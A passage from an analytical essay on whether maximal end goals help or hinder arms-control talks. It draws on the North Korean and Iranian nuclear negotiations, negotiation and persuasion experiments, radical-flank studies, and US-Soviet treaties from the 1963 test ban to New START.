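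The United States, which had the larger goal, rejected a limited deal with North Korea at Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex in return for relief from the main economic sanctions that the United Nations had imposed since 2016. Trump wanted North Korea to give up its weapons and its other facilities as well, and the summit ended without an agreement. Washington had its own reason to fear a partial deal, because trading sanctions relief for Yongbyon would have used up most of its leverage and left it little to bargain with for the warheads. In the running example, suppose A sees a 70 per cent chance of eventually getting the ban if it holds out, and no chance once it has made concessions for the limit. Holding out is then worth 7 to A, more than the limit would be worth even if A gave up nothing for it. If the true chance is 20 per cent, holding out is worth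 only 2. Washington may have overestimated its chances of getting the larger deal by holding out.

In 2022 North Korea passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible. Pauly warns in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that pressing for denuclearization can undermine deterrence, and suggests limiting conventional forces so that the two sides can reassure each other. Quite possibly, no choice of words would have persuaded the North Korean government to disarm, since it kept working on weapons whether American language was soft or harsh. The years from 1994 to 2002 show only that it would pause plutonium production in return for benefits.

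### Iran from zero enrichment to the 2015 agreement

Iran's case allows a closer comparison because the American position on whether Iran could enrich uranium at all changed several times. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, usually in spinning machines called centrifuges. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and weapons about 90 per cent, but reaching 60 per cent takes most of the effort needed to reach 90.

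| Date | Enrichment Washington would accept | Iran's programme, or the agreed limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | None | 164 centrifuges in a test array | Temporary suspension, then collapse |
| November 2013 | A limited amount | About 19,000 centrifuges installed; enrichment to 20 per cent | Interim deal: no enrichment above 5 per cent, no new centrifuges |
| July 2015 | A limited amount | Limit of 6,104 centrifuges, 5,060 of them enriching, to 3.67 per cent | Full agreement |
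| May 2018 | None | Within the 2015 limits | American withdrawal |
| June 2025 | None, after some wavering | Roughly 20,000 centrifuges; about 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent | War |
| November 2026 | None, with written guarantees | Main plants bombed; a stock of 60 per cent uranium still in Iran | Deadlock |

In 2003 Britain, France and Germany began negotiating with Iran, but the United States did not take part. Iran agreed in November 2004 to suspend enrichment temporarily, so the American demand for no enrichment did not rule out every small step. But the Europeans wanted the suspension to become permanent. Anthony Wanis-St John, in an article for PIN, observed that they made clear, immediate demands but offered vague, distant rewards. Only the United States could lift the most important sanctions, and it had not committed to doing so. In the spring of 2005 Iran proposed to start with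 about 3,000 centrifuges. The Europeans insisted on none, Iran resumed the suspended work, and by 2013 it had six times as many.

The United States relaxed its position in June 2006, when it joined an offer that could eventually have allowed enrichment in Iran, but Iran still refused. The United States still insisted that Iran suspend enrichment before direct talks, which Wanis-St John thought amounted to asking for everything in advance. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice also said that security assurances were "not on the table". Relaxing the end goal did not help much while the precondition remained and Iran feared an attack.

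Secret talks in Oman, which began in 2012, led to the breakthrough. In August 2013 American negotiators offered to consider very limited enrichment under close monitoring. By November Iran, the United States and the other major powers had an interim deal, which gave Iran access to $7 billion of its frozen money. Under the full agreement of July 2015, Iran removed two thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted intrusive inspections.

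The Obama administration had not given up its other aims, and it kept sanctions in place over Iran's missiles, its support for armed groups and its treatment of its own citizens. But it made the nuclear sanctions depend only on Iran's nuclear conduct. It also negotiated a law under which opponents in Congress would need two thirds of both houses to block the deal, and it worked to dissuade Israel from attacking on its own. The negotiators did not insist on a full confession about past weapons research, because American intelligence already knew most of what Iran would have had to admit. Pauly's interviews with American officials suggest that they understood the need to reassure Iran, though officials looking back on a success may credit their own strategy too much.

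### Other explanations for the Iranian concessions

Sanctions hurt Iran's economy, which shrank by 9 per cent from 2012 to 2014, and its crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013. Pauly tests whether this pressure was enough to win concessions by looking at what happened after Trump left the agreement in May 2018. When Iran made its earlier concessions, its oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day. Renewed sanctions cut exports back to that level in 2018 and to below half a million in 2020. This time Iran expanded its nuclear programme and eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

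Pressure alone therefore did not produce concessions. The new administration made twelve demands at once, including an end to enrichment and a retreat from Iran's regional alliances, and some of its officials spoke of overthrowing Iran's government. Washington had also just abandoned a deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to it. Each of these changes would have made refusal more likely, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

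The election of Hassan Rouhani, a relative moderate, as Iran's president in June 2013 must have helped, and many accounts give it the credit, but the secret channel had opened the year before, under his hardline predecessor. Pauly also plays down the American concession on enrichment. Richard Nephew, a former sanctions official, told him that Iran had long assumed it would keep some enrichment. Wanis-St John, by contrast, argued in 2014 that accepting an Iranian civilian programme had considerably widened the range of possible agreements. His view fits the record better, because Iran agreed to temporary suspensions under the zero-enrichment demand but never accepted a lasting settlement on those terms. Dropping the demand was probably necessary, though the refusal of 2006 shows that it was not enough.

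Washington, too, had reason to distrust partial deals because of past cheating. When Iran halted its organized weapons programme in 2003, it continued some of the research in secret, as documents Israel stole later confirmed. Critics of the 2015 agreement could reasonably argue that sanctions relief would strengthen a government waiting for the limits to expire. Each side feared that a deal would shift power towards the other.

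By 2021 Iran was asking the Biden administration to guarantee that no later president would abandon a restored agreement. An American official described the request to reporters as "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". Even if the administration softened its own aims, it could not bind later presidents.

### War and negotiation in 2025 and 2026

Talks resumed in April 2025 with Oman as the intermediary. The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested on television that Iran might continue enriching to 3.67 per cent, and said the next day that it must eliminate enrichment altogether. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the next planned round of talks, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. It is hard to blame the zero-enrichment demand alone for the failure of the talks, because Iran could not be sure what the United States was demanding.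 The attack also confirmed Iran's old suspicion that negotiating would not protect it.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The memorandum required Iran, at minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, while Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to officials in AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The memorandum left the remaining issues to a final agreement due within 60 days. Even after two wars, the governments were able to sign a limited agreement by postponing the question of enrichment. But fighting resumed about two weeks later, according to the Iranian foreign minister, and the 17 August deadline passed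 without a settlement.

Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* reported that by November Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and never resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what use an agreement would be if war resumed two months later. He was willing to discuss the uranium enriched to 60 per cent but not to send it abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran's security chief also ruled out exporting it.

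This dispute comes close to the abrupt shift that Fearon and Powell described. Iran could not recover uranium it had shipped abroad, though it could enrich diluted uranium again if it still had working centrifuges. Washington could withdraw a sanctions waiver in a day. Iran did ship out nearly all its enriched uranium under the 2015 agreement, so its present refusal does not reflect a fixed principle. One likely reason for the change is distrust after the American withdrawal and two wars. Another is that the present stock is much closer to weapons grade, and a government that wanted to keep the option of a bomb would refuse to export it even if it trusted Washington.

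In early December Araghchi told an interviewer that Washington could win Iran's trust by meeting seven Iranian demands, or by taking confidence-building steps that would allow technical talks on the demands to begin. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) also quotes him saying "the path of diplomacy is not closed". By then Iran was setting its own conditions, the Strait of Hormuz was still closed to most shipping, and the American navy was maintaining its blockade.

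## Experiments on large first requests and on radical allies

In the talks with North Korea and Iran, leaders, sanctions and military threats changed at about the same time as Washington's stated goals, which makes the effect of the goals hard to isolate. For half a century, psychologists have avoided this problem in experiments by making a large request to some people and not to others. Their results are the best evidence that a party gets more by asking for a lot, but they have nearly always studied demands rather than end goals.

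### First offers as anchors

People who have just seen a number tend to give estimates close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In a negotiation, the first offer can be the anchor. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which whoever made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better price. The size of the offer also strongly predicted the final price. But the advantage disappeared when the other party focused on information inconsistent with that offer, such as the worst price the opponent would accept. Government delegations prepare by estimating their opponents' limits, so anchors probably affect them less than they affect volunteers.

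*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 means that the average person in one group did better than about 84 per cent of the other group.

| Comparison | Average effect | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
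| Value of the deal to the party that moves first | +0.42 | −0.13 to +0.32 |
| Value of the deal after an ambitious first offer, compared with a moderate one | +1.14 | +0.32 or more |
| Likelihood of a deal after an ambitious offer | −0.42 | Little sign of bias |
| Other side's satisfaction after an ambitious offer | −0.40 | About the same |

Journals are more likely to publish striking results, which inflates the averages. After Petrowsky and colleagues corrected for this, the benefit of moving first might have been zero. The benefit of an ambitious offer shrank but probably did not disappear, since it also appeared in two large new experiments they ran.

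Those benefits were measured only in negotiations that ended in a deal. In the running example, A pays B 2 for the partial limit and keeps 4. Suppose an ambitious opening cuts the payment to 1, so A keeps 5. If a moderate opening leads to a deal 90 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to A. The ambitious opening is better only if it leads to a deal more than 72 per cent of the time, because 0.72 × 5 is also 3.6. A study that left out the failed talks would show a gain for A whatever the failure rate.

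Anchors also had less effect in complicated negotiations. The average effect on the value of a deal was 1.17 when the parties had one issue to settle and 0.71 when they had three or more. Arms control treaties usually have dozens. There is also little sign of a strong anchor in the Iranian talks. After years of Western demands for no enrichment, the 2015 agreement allowed Iran more centrifuges than it had proposed in 2005. But Iran had installed many more in the meantime, and the final number might have been even higher without the demand for no enrichment.

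### Offence and impasse

In the new experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues, more than 2,100 Americans played the buyer of either a pharmaceutical plant, negotiating only the price, or a café, negotiating several issues. Buyers of the plant could pay at most $25 million, and the seller opened at $21 million, $26 million, $31 million or $36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers, but they also led buyers to expect failure more often and to think less of the seller as a future partner.

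Anger explained more of the expected failures than any other reaction measured, including the buyers' awareness of their financial limits. But the seller was a script that rejected every counteroffer below its opening price. When that price was $36 million, the buyer therefore faced a fixed demand it could not meet, which is harsher than a high opening price from a seller willing to lower it.

In two experiments, Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues (2012, *Starting high and ending with nothing*) found that extreme first offers offended people and caused some to walk away. Negotiators with little power took no more offence than powerful ones, but they were the ones who left. Most bargaining models would predict the opposite, because the weaker party usually has more to lose if talks fail. If the result holds for governments, a powerful state that opens with a maximal demand is more likely to drive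 away a weak counterpart than its strength would suggest.

Governments are less free to walk out in anger than volunteers in a laboratory, who lose very little by leaving. In 2018, for example, the quarrel over the "Libya model" only briefly disrupted plans for the Singapore summit, because both leaders wanted to meet. Offence probably does the most damage when one side is already close to indifferent about a deal.

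The experiments may still understate how often large demands end talks. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021), in *Negotiation Impasses*, reviewed the tasks that researchers use to study breakdowns and concluded that these tasks bias participants towards agreement. Only seven of the 90 studies that Petrowsky and colleagues combined provided evidence on failed talks, and all seven studied single-issue negotiations.

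Researchers also know little about what happens the next time the parties meet, since 357 of the 374 results came from one-time encounters. *Winning a battle but losing the war* argues that a negotiator who relies on extreme anchors may gain at first but lose later as others learn of the tactic. It cites an experiment in which experienced negotiators usually won larger profits, but not when they had a reputation for taking as much as they could. Governments negotiate with the same few counterparts for decades, so a bad reputation should hurt them more than it hurts participants in a one-time experiment.

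### A large request followed by a smaller one

A party can also ask for a great deal, accept a refusal and then ask for less. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique, which Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced in 1975. In one of their experiments, someone asked students on an American campus to work with young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. After they refused, the same person asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Other students heard only the zoo request, or heard it after a different request of similar size.

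Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, repeated the experiment in Germany. According to SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, the new experiment had 410 participants, all approached on the Cologne campus, compared with 72 in the original. A reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2021) reproduce the share who agreed to the zoo trip in each version.

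| What people heard before the zoo request | 1975 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The two-year request, which they refused | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| A request of similar size | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Nothing | 33.3% | 37.9% |

The technique worked again, although its advantage over simply asking fell from about 21 percentage points to 13. The researchers left out the few people who accepted the two-year request, which probably made the technique look slightly less effective than it was, since those people would presumably have agreed to the zoo request as well.

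Cialdini argues that people feel they should return a concession. The person who drops from two years to two hours seems to have given something up, so the listener gives something too. This explains why an earlier request of similar size did not help. It also implies that the same person must make both requests, which Cialdini's team tested in another 1975 experiment. When a second person made the smaller request, only about one in ten agreed, fewer than when nobody had asked for anything beforehand. *To comply or not comply*, by Snyder and Cunningham, describes a similar test by telephone. People who had refused to answer 50 questions for one organisation were then reluctant to answer 30 for another, while about half of those who had first agreed to answer eight questions also agreed to answer the 30.

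If governments respond the same way, A could gain by demanding a full ban, accepting B's refusal and then asking for the partial limit. It would gain nothing if a campaign group demanded the ban and A's diplomats asked for the limit, because B would owe the diplomats no concession. Nor would A gain much by offering the limit while keeping the ban as its end goal, because B would have no reason to see the offer as a concession unless A gave up the ban or appeared to.

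B's officials may also recognise the retreat as what Iklé and Leites called a sham concession, since professional negotiators watch for such moves. Delay may weaken the effect too, and governments often take months to change a position. Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues had waitresses offer dessert and, if the customer refused, offer tea or coffee either immediately or three minutes later. Offering dessert first raised orders for tea and coffee only when the second offer was immediate. When Soviet delegates retreated to partial measures in 1957, the Western powers did not reciprocate.

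Refusing a large request can make some people less willing to accept a smaller one. The University of Texas at Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) reports on research that included three experiments with 710 people. The technique could backfire with people who think in abstract terms, who rated themselves as more selfish after turning down an extreme request. They may have taken one refusal as evidence of what kind of person they were. By analogy, a government that has told its public why it will never accept a ban might find that the same arguments count against a limit. No experiment has tested this with a cabinet, but officials do have to defend their earlier speeches.

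Thomas Feeley and colleagues pooled 35 years of research on the technique and found that it clearly increased the number of people who said yes, according to the University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012). Its effect on what people then did was small, a correlation of 0.126, and could have been due to chance. If half of all the people approached carried out the request, that correlation would mean about 56 per cent of those who had first heard the large request did so, compared with 44 per cent of the others. This is a serious weakness for arms control, because a state that signs a limit out of momentary obligation may not ratify it, pay for inspections or observe it ten years later.

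### Radical allies

A campaign group that asks for a ban may help a government that asks for a limit by changing how the public sees the government's proposal. Social scientists call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It can help the moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, or harm them through guilt by association.

The best-known test of this idea is the sociologist Herbert Haines's 1984 study of the finances of American civil rights organisations. He found that outside donors gave much more to moderate groups during the 1960s, as other Black organisations became more radical and riots broke out in the cities. Haines concluded that the radicals had made the moderates more attractive to white donors. But donors may also have been responding to the moderates' own successes, or to a general rise in concern about civil rights. The radicals also differed from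 the moderates in both aims and methods, so their history cannot show whether a larger demand helps by itself.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, in which an activist group's aims and methods were varied separately. Participants read about this group and then about a moderate group, which was described in the same words to everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. In the climate experiment, it wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to stop using all fossil fuels within a year. The first group's members either marched peacefully or used tactics such as blocking traffic, damaging property and throwing stones at cars.

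| The other group's aims and tactics | Support for the moderate animal rights group | Support for the moderate climate group |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in both, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations. This small effect is roughly an eighth of the average effect of an ambitious first offer on the value of a deal. Radical aims had no detectable effect on support in either experiment.

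A government that calls for a total ban, or a lawful campaign for a halt to advanced AI, combines radical aims with peaceful tactics. Support for the moderates was slightly higher when the other group had this combination than when it was moderate in every way, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Radical aims greatly reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, that group's support averaged 2.53, compared with 4.46 when its aims were moderate, a drop about twice as large as the one caused by radical tactics.

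Although the moderate groups gained support, participants who read about radical tactics were neither more nor less willing to eat less meat or support climate policies. A moderate group with more supporters may eventually win a vote or a seat at the talks, but these experiments give no reason to expect that voters will be more likely to want a limited agreement because someone else has demanded a total one.

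Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design encouraged people to contrast the groups, because they read about one straight after the other. In real disputes, opponents of a movement also try to persuade the public that its moderates and radicals are the same people. In a field study published in 2024 that avoided the first problem, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same British adults before and after members of Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and the rise was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil.

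The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, and a United Nations climate summit was under way in the same weeks, so part of the increase may have had another cause. The protest is also a better test of tactics than of aims, because Just Stop Oil was demanding an end to new oil and gas licences, and Friends of the Earth also opposed them.

These results seem to conflict with Cialdini's finding that people who had just refused one person were less likely to help another. The difference may be that his participants had to do something themselves, whereas people in the flank studies only had to judge two groups of activists. A foreign ministry that has just rejected a ban is in much the same position as Cialdini's participants, and its voters are more like the people in the flank studies. A radical campaign could therefore make the public a little friendlier to moderate campaigners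 without making the ministry any more willing to sign a limit.

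## Limited nuclear treaties and the elimination goals that accompanied them

The experiments measured reactions over minutes or weeks, but nuclear treaties take years to negotiate. Between 1963 and 2010 Washington and Moscow concluded several limited nuclear agreements, often while one or both leaders were publicly calling for something much larger. Talk of complete disarmament in the 1950s had mostly accompanied failure, so these later successes make it easier to see what the larger goal contributed.

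### The test ban of 1963

By the late 1950s fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people in many countries, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a ban on all tests. In April 1959 President Eisenhower proposed stopping only atmospheric tests, but Khrushchev refused because states could continue testing elsewhere. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties, one banning all tests, with inspections, and the other banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, without inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both.

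Negotiations for a complete test ban stalled over the number of inspections allowed each year. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air but could not always distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites on Soviet territory. They had once asked for 20 visits a year and by early 1963 had come down to seven. Khrushchev offered three. He believed American officials had told his diplomats that three would be enough, and he complained that the Americans had made him look foolish in front of his colleagues by asking for more. Iklé and Leites had described a very similar hypothetical dispute two years earlier, but in their example there were numbers both sides would have accepted.

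On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept the partial ban. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a text ten days later. Leaving out underground tests had removed the need for inspections, so the Americans lowered the minimum number of inspections they would accept from seven to zero. Khrushchev had also asked for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances but did not insist on it.

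The preamble to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty still calls for an end to all nuclear tests and for general and complete disarmament. Moscow kept its end goal but stopped using it as a reason to refuse a partial ban. The Western offer had barely changed since August 1962, so the Soviet demand for a complete ban cannot have been as firm as it sounded. But Khrushchev's circumstances had changed. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in October 1962, Soviet scientists had finished a very large series of tests that December, and Moscow was quarrelling openly with China. He may have insisted on a complete ban in 1962 partly because he did not yet want to stop testing.

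The two superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before.

| | Tests before the treaty | Tests after it | Yearly average before | Yearly average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (1945–1992) | About 330 | About 700 | 18 | 24 |
| Soviet Union (1949–1990) | About 220 | About 495 | 16 | 18 |

The American increase was partly a concession to win support for the treaty at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, agreed to support the ban on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards. The government would run an active programme of underground tests, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere, and improve its ability to detect foreign tests. Kennedy accepted all four, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

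Supporters of a complete test ban could fairly complain that the partial ban of 1963 had set them back, because it removed most of the fallout that had worried the public and gave the laboratories a promise of continued work. The next serious attempt at a complete ban began only in 1977. But without the partial ban there would probably have been no treaty at all in 1963, since neither side would compromise on inspections and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban. The treaty also did a great deal for public health, even if it made a complete ban harder to reach.

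### Limits without abolition: SALT I

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) are a useful comparison because nobody in them was seriously pursuing abolition. They began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972, the ABM Treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. According to the historian James Cameron, these agreements fitted Schelling's idea of arms control well, and by 1985 Schelling was complaining that later negotiations had "gone off the tracks".

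The Interim Agreement capped launchers but not the warheads each missile could carry. Both countries fitted their missiles with several warheads, and their arsenals grew through the 1970s. Modest aims had made the talks manageable, but the result was not especially effective. Even with these modest aims, the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress he could support the agreements only if it also paid for a new missile submarine and a new bomber.

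### The zero option, 1981 to 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles there from 1983 unless negotiations made this unnecessary. Of these, 108 would be fast Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest slower cruise missiles. On 18 November 1981 Reagan announced that he would cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this type, which carried about 1,100 warheads.

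Reagan asked Moscow to give up existing missiles in return for an American promise not to build others. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, thought the proposal unrealistic, and many observers suspected that its main champion in the Pentagon, Richard Perle, liked it because the Soviets would reject it. It also had sincere supporters in Europe, especially West German Social Democrats who wanted no new missiles on either side.

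In July 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the mountains near Geneva and, on their own authority, worked out a compromise short of zero. Each side would have kept 75 launchers in Europe. Each American launcher would have held four cruise missiles, for a total of 300 warheads, and each Soviet launcher three warheads, for a total of 225. The United States would have given up the Pershing II altogether. Officials in Washington objected that the Soviets would keep their fast missiles while the Americans kept only slow ones. Moscow rejected the compromise too, so the American attachment to zero was not the only reason it failed.

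| Date | American missiles | Soviet missiles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | None | None | Moscow refused |
| July 1982 | 75 cruise missile launchers in Europe | 75 SS-20 launchers in Europe, 90 in Asia | Both governments refused |
| October 1986 | None in Europe, 100 warheads in the United States | None in Europe, 100 warheads in Asia | Agreed in outline, but tied to missile defence |
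| December 1987 | None | None | Treaty signed |

The American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out. But the deployment made refusing the zero option less attractive to Moscow. Suppose that keeping the SS-20s was worth 5 to the Soviet Union and facing the new American missiles was worth −8. If Moscow put the chance of deployment at *p*, refusing was worth 5 − 8*p* and accepting was worth 0. With large crowds protesting in Western Europe, Moscow might have put *p* at 0.5, which made refusal worth 1. Once the missiles were in place, *p* was 1 and refusal was worth −3, so accepting the zero option became the better choice even though its wording had not changed.

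This arithmetic leaves out the four years between the deployment and the treaty. Moscow accepted zero only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and decided that the Soviet economy could not sustain another round of the arms race. Reagan could not have known in 1982 that such a leader would take power. By holding out he got a better treaty than Nitze's, but Europe had no limit on these missiles during the dangerous tension of 1983.

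### Reykjavik

By then both leaders wanted much more than a treaty on missiles in Europe. Minutes of a secret White House meeting in December 1984, quoted by War on the Rocks, record that Reagan's "goal is the total elimination of nuclear weapons". He had no public support to gain by saying this in private, so it is better evidence of his sincerity than a public speech would be. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in three stages by 2000. Many American officials dismissed the plan as propaganda, according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, but Reagan welcomed it.

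The first stage of Gorbachev's plan, as the Nuclear Museum describes it, would have halved intercontinental missiles and required both countries to renounce tests of weapons in space. The test ban was aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, and the two men exchanged letters about SDI through the summer of 1986. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, a doctoral dissertation (Nelson, 2013), reports that in June Gorbachev said he could accept laboratory research if both sides promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years. Reagan offered seven and a half years. In September Gorbachev lowered his figure to a maximum of 15, asked whether Reagan truly wanted disarmament, and suggested a quick meeting in London or Iceland.

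Reagan and Gorbachev met at Hofdi House in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. The Americans expected a preparatory session. The Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik* recounts that Secretary of State George Shultz had told Reagan the Soviets were working from "our script", while Gorbachev was preparing a completely new set of proposals. Gorbachev also gave his aides the narrower goal of getting the Pershing II missiles out of Europe, calling them "a gun pressed to our temple".

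On Saturday Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons, those that could reach the other country's homeland, and to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe. He dropped his demand to count British and French missiles. That night Nitze and the Soviet chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, led a group of experts who worked until morning and agreed to limit each side to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. On Sunday the leaders agreed that each side could keep 100 warheads on medium-range missiles, all outside Europe.

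Reagan and Gorbachev could have ended the Reykjavik summit with the outline of two treaties. But Gorbachev had presented his offers as a single package that included limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and as they argued about SDI, their proposals on everything else became more ambitious.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | Halve strategic weapons | Halve strategic weapons |
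| Next five years | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles | Eliminate all strategic offensive weapons |
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| SDI during those years | Research, development and testing that the treaty permits | Research and testing only in laboratories |
| After ten years | Either side may deploy defences | The two sides negotiate about what comes next |

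The difference in the second row mattered because ballistic missiles were the core of the Soviet arsenal, while the United States was stronger in bombers and cruise missiles, which the American proposal would have allowed. When Gorbachev pointed this out, Reagan replied that he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev agreed.

The final session ran from 3:25 to 6:50 that afternoon, with an hour's break, according to the U.S. State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986). The deciding issue was whether SDI tests had to stay in the laboratory. Reagan believed that this limit would kill the programme, which he had promised the American public not to trade away. He offered to share the finished technology, but Gorbachev answered that the Americans would not even share milking machines. Gorbachev would not abolish missiles on earth while an arms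 race began in space. As they parted, he told Reagan that he did not know what more he could have done. Reagan replied, in Christopher Klein's account, that Gorbachev could have said yes.

The size of the goal made this dispute harder to settle. A defence able to stop 200 warheads would stop 2 per cent of an arsenal of 10,000, but half of an arsenal of 400. A country can therefore tolerate some uncertainty about its rival's defences while it keeps thousands of warheads, but not when it is about to give up nearly all of them. Reagan feared instead that someone would cheat or that another country would build missiles, and he thought a defence would make abolition safe. In *National Security Decision Directive 250* of November 1986, published by the Office of the Historian, he explained that he had chosen ten years to balance the Soviet wish for a long delay in defences against his own wish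 to eliminate ballistic missiles quickly.

Either Reagan or Gorbachev might have given way on testing in space without losing much, since large-scale tests there were still years off. Notes of a Soviet leadership meeting on 30 October, published by the National Security Archive, show that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's wording on SDI research. But the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and force out some of his closest aides. The American military was also resisting even the narrower plan to abolish ballistic missiles, and produced enormous estimates of what it would need to spend on conventional forces instead.

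### Separating the missile treaty from missile defence

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would sign a treaty on medium-range missiles without an agreement on SDI. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom he had recently freed from internal exile, had urged him to drop the link earlier that month. Gorbachev then offered to include shorter-range missiles, and in July he gave up the 100 warheads in Asia as well. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them under mutual inspection.

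Reagan and Gorbachev both still wanted to abolish nuclear weapons when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The obstacle to the treaty had been Gorbachev's precondition, which tied a deal on the missiles to limits on the US Strategic Defense Initiative, rather than the goal of abolition. He gave up only that precondition, and the two leaders signed within ten months.

It is harder to establish whether the goal helped. The National Security Archive credits Gorbachev's abolition plan with creating the conditions for Reykjavik and the INF Treaty. The summit did produce useful terms, including the ceilings of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers that reappeared in START I, the 1991 strategic arms treaty. But those terms came from the experts' night session and the talks on medium-range missiles, while the more ambitious offers of Sunday afternoon led to no treaty.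 At most, one can fairly claim that two leaders who believed in abolition were willing to overrule officials who would have haggled over smaller cuts for years, and that a few of the leaders' decisions lasted.

The INF Treaty is also relevant to the old suspicion that governments propose sweeping disarmament in order to be refused. In 1955 Washington withdrew its terms after Moscow accepted them. In 1987 several prominent Westerners, including NATO's military commander, General Bernard Rogers, and former president Richard Nixon, wanted to do the same because they feared for the defence of Europe. Some of Reagan's officials may have intended the zero option to be refused, but Reagan meant it sincerely and signed the treaty.

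### The Prague speech and New START

Barack Obama revived the goal of abolition in Prague on 5 April 2009, when he committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. He stated this as an end goal without demanding it of anyone, adding that it might not happen in his lifetime and that the United States would keep an effective arsenal as long as others had one.

New START, which Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev signed in Prague a year later, required much less. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) lists its limits for each country: 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, with up to 18 inspections a year. The warhead ceiling was about 30 per cent below the previous treaty's maximum of 2,200. Negotiations took less than a year. There is no sign that Russia held back because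 of the Prague speech. Medvedev had endorsed the same distant goal in a joint statement with Obama a few days before it, and the hardest arguments were over missile defence and sharing missile-test data.

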